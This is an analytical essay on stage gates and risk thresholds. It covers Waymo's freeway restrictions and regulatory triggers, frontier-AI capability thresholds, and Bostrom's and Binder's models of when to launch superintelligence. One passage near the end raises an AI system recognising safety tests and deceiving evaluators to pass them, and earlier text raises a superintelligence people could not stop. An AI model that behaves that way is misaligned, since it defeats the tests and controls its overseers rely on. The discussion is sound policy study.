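A stage gate is the check a system must pass before its use can expand, plus the conditions for cutting its use back. It needs an indicator that people can count often enough to learn from. For Waymo, illegal passes of school buses and entries into closed lanes are better early indicators than serious crashes. The count should include every such event, whatever its cause, so that one caused by a remote assistant's error counts as much as one caused by a software fault.

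The standard for counting failures should stay the same when the system changes. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives the example of an aircraft that uses learned software to find its way while taxiing, with a safeguard that disengages the software if the aircraft strays too far. If engineers later allow the aircraft to stray further, they should keep counting failures against the original limit. Otherwise, relaxing the limit would make the safety record look better.

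The trigger is the count at which someone must act. Suppose the regulator will tolerate an average of one closed-lane entry a month and sets the trigger at four. A fleet at the tolerable rate would reach four in 2% of months, while a fleet averaging five entries would in 73%. Lowering the trigger to three would catch the worse fleet in 88% of months but raise false alarms to 8% of months. These percentages assume independent incidents, so several cars making the same mistake on one day should be a separate trigger. In May, seven entries in a day led Waymo to restrict freeway driving. In the autumn, eight incidents over about five weeks did not end freeway driving, and the state intervened after three more. A trigger agreed in advance would have removed the discretion over when to act.

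Someone also needs the authority to stop the system. The Austin school district lacked it and could only ask. In 2023 the California DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet and later suspended its driverless permits, as InsideEVs reported. Rules that the DMV adopted in April 2026 allow narrower restrictions, which let it close the freeways to Waymo and leave ordinary streets open, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Local emergency officials can also declare temporary zones that driverless cars must leave, Sierra Daily News reports. On the freeway in November, highway patrol officers had to use their own cars to keep the Waymo from passing them.

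Waymo's responses show how much faster a restriction can be than a repair.

| Failure | First known incident | Response | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | 22 September 2025 | Software fix complete on 17 November | 56 |
| Entering closed lanes in the Bay Area | 18 May 2026 | Freeway driving restricted on 19 May | 1 |
| Forgetting a police hand signal | 8 May 2026 | Software fix complete on 6 November | 182 |

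A company should therefore be able to restrict the operating domain or restore an earlier version of the software even before it understands the fault. It also needs a safe way to take the cars off the road. During the San Francisco power cut in December 2025, stalled Waymos held up an emergency vehicle for 40 minutes and staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*.

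The gate should include conditions for the system's return. California's order requires Waymo to show that it has taken "effective corrective actions", but sets no numerical standard. A regulator could require the cars to handle 300 varied lane closures without an error, with safety drivers on board, which would put the upper bound on the error rate at about one per 100 closures. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company may run freeway tests with safety drivers outside California, so it could still collect this evidence during a ban on driverless service.

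Withdrawing a system can also cause harm, and how much depends on how much of the service stops. Waymo estimates that its cars prevent one serious-injury crash every eight days when they drive 4 million miles a week. In autumn 2025 they drove about half that distance, so grounding the whole fleet for the 56 days before the school-bus fix was complete would have led to three or four more such crashes, if human drivers had covered the same miles. The Austin district's request would have stopped the cars in one city for about a quarter of the week, which would have led to a small fraction of those additional crashes.

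Waymo can still operate on ordinary streets under the freeway ban, but rides may take longer and cost more. Some passengers will take the freeway with a human driver instead, and the regulator should count any extra crashes on those trips against the ban.

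## When the worst case cannot be undone

A regulator can release a driverless fleet in stages because, if something fails at one stage, people can still restrict the cars and correct the fault. Some researchers fear that the most advanced AI could fail in a way that makes correction impossible. Their main worry is superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work. If such a system had goals that conflicted with human survival, and people could not stop it, they would have no later stage in which to correct the fault.

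The regulator of such a system has no past catastrophes from which to estimate their rate. By the rule of three, showing that a launch has less than a 1% chance of catastrophe would take 300 launches without one, and the first catastrophe would end the trial. Smaller incidents provide some evidence, but Byrnes's warning that harmless tests may differ too much from real use applies to them too.

There is also no agreed baseline. Driverless cars can naturally be compared with human drivers, but there is no equivalent for an AI that could do almost any kind of work.

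### Thresholds based on what a model can do

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly use capability thresholds instead of probabilities. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers safeguards. For example, a company might decide to restrict access to a model and guard its files against theft once the model can give a beginner substantial help with making a biological weapon.

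The main reason is that risk estimates for rare or new catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and tend to give a very broad range instead of a clear cutoff (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Testing can show whether a model can do a task, but not how many people will try to misuse it.

That missing number, how many people attempt an attack, can matter as much as the model's ability. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If ten people try each year, expected successful attacks rise from 0.01 to 0.1 a year. If a hundred try, they rise from 0.1 to 1. The model crosses the same capability threshold in both cases, but successful attacks go from an average of one every ten years with ten attackers to one every year with a hundred.

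*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism. Some companies link their thresholds to general scenarios of harm, but this mostly captures whether a harm is possible and often leaves out outside factors such as who might attack. That makes it harder for developers to justify a safeguard or decide how strong it should be. In the example with ten attackers, a safeguard that stopped the model from helping nine of them would cut the expected number of attacks from 0.1 a year to about 0.02. A company that knows only that its model has crossed a threshold can't tell whether that reduction is enough.

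Some researchers would therefore define thresholds directly by likelihood and impact. A compromise is to keep the capability threshold as the trigger but publish the scenario behind it and the number of attackers it assumes. Outsiders could then challenge the assumption, and the company could revise the threshold if the number of attackers changed.

### Comparing each model with the last

Many developers also use *marginal risk*, the difference between a model's risk and that of some baseline. The idea resembles positive risk balance, but companies choose different baselines. According to Ziosi and colleagues, these include human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models.

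A baseline that moves with each release can hide a growing risk. If each new model is allowed to be up to 10% riskier than the one before, ten releases can make the risk 2.6 times as high without any model failing the test. As with the retrained mammogram software, the remedy is to compare every version with a fixed baseline. Companies that compare themselves with competitors have an additional problem, because one reckless release makes the next one look acceptable.

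Ziosi and colleagues list open problems without offering solutions. They sort the problems by whether the science is unsettled, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or developers have failed to apply methods that experts already agree on. They class the lack of acceptance criteria tied to actual harm as a conflict with established risk management. Better tests of what models can do would not solve that problem, since someone would still have to decide how much harm is acceptable.

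### Proposals for intolerable risk

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". At the same meeting, 27 countries and the European Union announced that they intended to define such thresholds too. Under the words "unless adequately mitigated", a company may still release a system that crosses a threshold if its safeguards are good enough. The effect of a threshold therefore depends heavily on who judges the safeguards.

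In response to these promises, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, recommended that developers estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm, compare it with a suitable base case, and leave a margin of safety for errors in the estimate. Suppose a company's threshold is a model completing 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. If the model completes 30% in testing, but users may later find ways to raise that by 20 percentage points, the company should act at 30%.

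Their first draft covered only malicious use of a model's abilities. After consulting other experts, they added large-scale discrimination, economic disruption and other harms that might build up as organisations adopt AI for important decisions. These harms deserve attention, but including them makes "intolerable" cover very different cases. A government can discover that an algorithm has discriminated against job applicants, withdraw it and compensate them. The case for acting before there is firm evidence is much stronger when nobody could undo the harm.

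Raman and colleagues ask for "good, not perfect" thresholds but do not specify exact red lines. They would err on the side of safety where data are scarce, and they want people outside the companies to help set the limits.

Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies have begun to decide how much risk society should tolerate. In established industries, a regulator usually sets the limit before a company applies to operate. An AI company that sets its own limit can change it when its next model is about to exceed that limit. Ziosi and colleagues similarly warn that some new AI safety practices may undermine established risk management.

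A company's published threshold is still better than none, because outsiders can see whether the company has kept to it. But it can't replace a public decision about how much risk is acceptable, especially when the product also endangers everyone who never agreed to use it.

Ziosi and colleagues report that Meta assesses the benefits of release as well as the risks, and that Anthropic's 2025 policy weighed risks against benefits when setting its deployment standards. The researchers doubt that cost-benefit analysis suits such decisions, because uncertainty is great and many harms are hard to quantify. One alternative is robust decision making, which planners use for climate risks. They test each option against many possible futures and look for one that does tolerably well in most of them, but nobody has yet shown that this works for frontier AI.

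### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) attempts the cost-benefit calculation anyway. He compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that shared human goals might cure most of the diseases that kill them, including ageing. Refusing to build it therefore also risks lives.

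He counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. A successful launch would keep their yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

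(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The result depends heavily on the size of the potential gain and on how much people value the distant future. At a 3% discount rate, a year of life counts for about 3% less for each year it lies in the future, so a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as one today.

| Life after a successful launch | Discount rate | Highest risk at which launching beats never launching |
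|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | None | 97% |
| 60 years | None | 33% |
| 1,400 years | 3% | 44% |
| 1,400 years, each twice as good as now | 3% | 72% |

The second row describes a superintelligence that adds 20 years to people's lives but doesn't stop ageing. Most of the 97% therefore comes from the assumption that a superintelligence would let people live for many centuries. There is no evidence for that assumption comparable to Waymo's mileage.

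### What changes if waiting makes the launch safer

The simplest model offers only two choices, launching now or never. Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers reduce the risk. Launching immediately is best only if

p ≤ (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) / (m<sub>0</sub> + r)

where p is the risk of catastrophe today and r is the rate at which research lowers it. The yearly death rate is m<sub>0</sub> before the launch (1/40) and m<sub>1</sub> after it (1/1,400). If research achieves nothing, r is zero and the limit is 97% again. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the limit falls to 19%.

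In the model, the best delay depends on the launch's initial risk. If that risk is 20%, waiting a year would lower it to 18%, adding 2 percentage points to everyone's chance of surviving the launch. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and they would have had an 80% chance of benefiting, so waiting would also lower the average person's chance of benefiting by about 2 points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best delay is only eight months. If the initial risk were 50%, the first year of research would lower it by 5 points, and the best delay would be more than nine years.

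| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

A launch can still be dangerous after a long delay. In each case in the 10% row, people would launch with a 19% chance of extinction, because by then another year of research would save fewer lives than would be lost during that year.

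Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year also makes short delays look more harmful than they are. It would mean about 200 million deaths a year among the world's 8 billion people, but his figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or less than 0.8%. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, while most people alive today will die decades from now. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, a short delay would be worthwhile under the actual death rate at any risk above about 6%, instead of 19%.

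Bostrom also allows for people valuing each extra year less as their lives grow longer. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. But in the central version of his model, before discounting, someone with 40 years left would accept the toss if winning raised that to a little over 102. Anyone who would refuse that bet should want a longer delay than he calculates.

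### A pause just before the launch

In Bostrom's fuller model, a delay is most useful once developers have built an AI capable enough to launch but have not yet released it widely. Researchers can then study the actual system instead of guessing what it will be like. He assumes they would cut the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that. At these rates, the risk would fall by almost half in 16 months.

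If the risk started at 50%, the best pause in one of his scenarios would be 16 months, and the risk at launch would be 26%. If it started at 80%, the best pause would be 6.3 years, and the risk at launch would be 32%. He advises developing the system quickly, then taking more time before fully deploying it.

The "swift" half of the advice is more troubling. In another scenario, the technology would normally take 20 years to arrive, and researchers would reduce the risk of extinction by 5% a year in the meantime. If the risk starts at 50% and people could have the technology at once, the best choice in the model is to take it and launch after the same 16-month pause. The risk would then be 26%, compared with about 10% if they had let the 20 years pass and paused briefly at the end. The higher risk is worthwhile in the model because so many people alive now would die during those 20 years.

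Bostrom also adds safety tests, so people launch sooner if a system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. The tests in his model are weak, since a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe passes four times out of five. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lower the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years while the risk rises slightly, from 15% to 17%.

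Bostrom notes that tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results affect their decision. The tests must also measure how the system will behave after release. Raman and colleagues include deception of evaluators among the dangers that need thresholds, and a dangerous system that could recognise a test might still pass it. A late pause would then reduce the risk much less than Bostrom assumes.

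### Who would live and who would die

Averaging life expectancy across a population can justify sacrificing most of the people in it. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than 40, so the launch would pass Bostrom's simplest test. This example is based on a footnote in his paper, where he writes that the risk can also stand for the share of the population expected to die.

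Bostrom's simplest model is not a complete guide to what people should accept, and he discusses distribution separately. Most fears about superintelligence concern a danger that everyone would share, which is less unfair than choosing victims, but the benefits might not be shared. If a tenth of the population received the treatments and everyone else still had 40 years, the average after a successful launch would be 176 years, and launching would raise the average even at a risk of up to 77%. Nine people in ten would gain no extra years and face a large chance of death. Koopman and Widen's proposed condition for cars, that risk must not be shifted onto particular groups, would rule out such a launch.

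Consent raises a similar difficulty. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that a surgeon asks for the patient's consent, whereas here a planner would decide for everyone. Bostrom replies that a patient also needs to know the odds, and that working them out doesn't settle who should decide. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but a company that launched because of it would still impose the risk on everyone else. No existing body can consent for all of humanity the way a council can for its city.

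Other readers object that the calculation leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude, which superintelligence could lead to. They also argue that ordinary medicine might extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom examines this possibility and finds that if deaths from other causes fell sharply, the best pause in his 50% example would grow from 16 months to more than six years. But he doesn't estimate how likely such medical progress is, so his main results treat superintelligence as the only way to escape ageing.

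In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström rejects the policy of speeding up AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that an AI catastrophe could kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom's reasoning implies that older people should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less time to wait for the benefits. Häggström's objection shows that someone can consider his own survival and still oppose haste if he thinks the risk is high enough. Bostrom accepts that people may disagree for this reason, or because they care about others who will outlive them.

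### How much later generations count

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. Bostrom deliberately leaves them out of this calculation, and says in the paper that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, all things considered. In 2003 he showed that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely.

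Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, asks instead when launching AGI would give humanity as a whole the best chance of survival. Research can reduce the risk from AI, but waiting for it leaves humanity exposed to other dangers, such as engineered diseases. The best time to launch is when another year of research would raise the chance of a safe launch by only as much as the other dangers would lower the chance of surviving until then.

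Binder's rule can require a much longer wait than Bostrom's model. Suppose the other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and research cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year. By Binder's rule, people should wait until the risk from AI has fallen to about 1%. If the risk starts at 20%, that would take 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's model. At the present death rate, about 1.8 billion people would die in those 29 years, and a successful launch might have saved many of them. If the other dangers instead had a 1% chance of ending humanity each year, the wait would be about eight years.

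Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warns that it is rational for people who care only about their own survival to accept more risk than that. A new safety technique might therefore encourage them to launch earlier, so it may not always make humanity safer.

Defenders of a faster launch reply that the case for long delays depends on the moral assumption that people who may never exist should weigh heavily against those already alive, which many people don't accept. One reader of Bostrom's paper cites falling birth rates and a survey in which people, when asked directly, did not find extinction uniquely bad. Another answers that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years, which would make little sense if nobody cared about later generations. Both can be right, since people may care about the future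 but less than they care about their own families.

Concern for future people can justify a delay of years even if it is weaker than concern for those alive now. A third reader recalculated Bostrom's results for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a 20% starting risk and research that cuts it by 10% a year, the delay grew from eight months to 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%. These people would still expect to live for 1,008 years.

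### Who could pause

Bostrom stresses that his results don't by themselves support any particular policy, partly because nobody controls the launch date. He lists many ways a pause could do harm. It could come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help more. Developers might move to countries with weaker rules, or into secret military programmes. Computing power could also keep growing, so that AI advanced more suddenly when the pause ended.

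The form of the pause affects these dangers. A leading developer could use its lead to do extra safety work, then launch before competitors caught up. This kind of pause needs no new law and ends by itself, but Bostrom thought, at the time of writing, that any company's lead was at most a few months. A government ban could last longer, though it might exempt the armed forces or never end. An international ban would leave fewer places for the work to continue, but enforcing it could require intrusive surveillance, and a mistaken ban would be harder to reverse.

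He also describes a smaller agreement, in which leading projects in the United States and China would stop large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. In the scenario that gave the 16-month pause, waiting at least 3.6 months is best for every starting risk he considers from 5% to 99%. People might therefore support a short late pause without first agreeing on the risk, as they might with the limit on how many cars one failure can reach.

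That agreement would depend on researchers making rapid progress once they had the system to study. If they cut the risk by only 2% a year during the pause, then in Bostrom's basic model, anyone who put the risk at 50% would do better to launch immediately. A developer that asked for more time could strengthen its case by naming the tests it would run and the results that would lead it to launch, wait longer or abandon the system.
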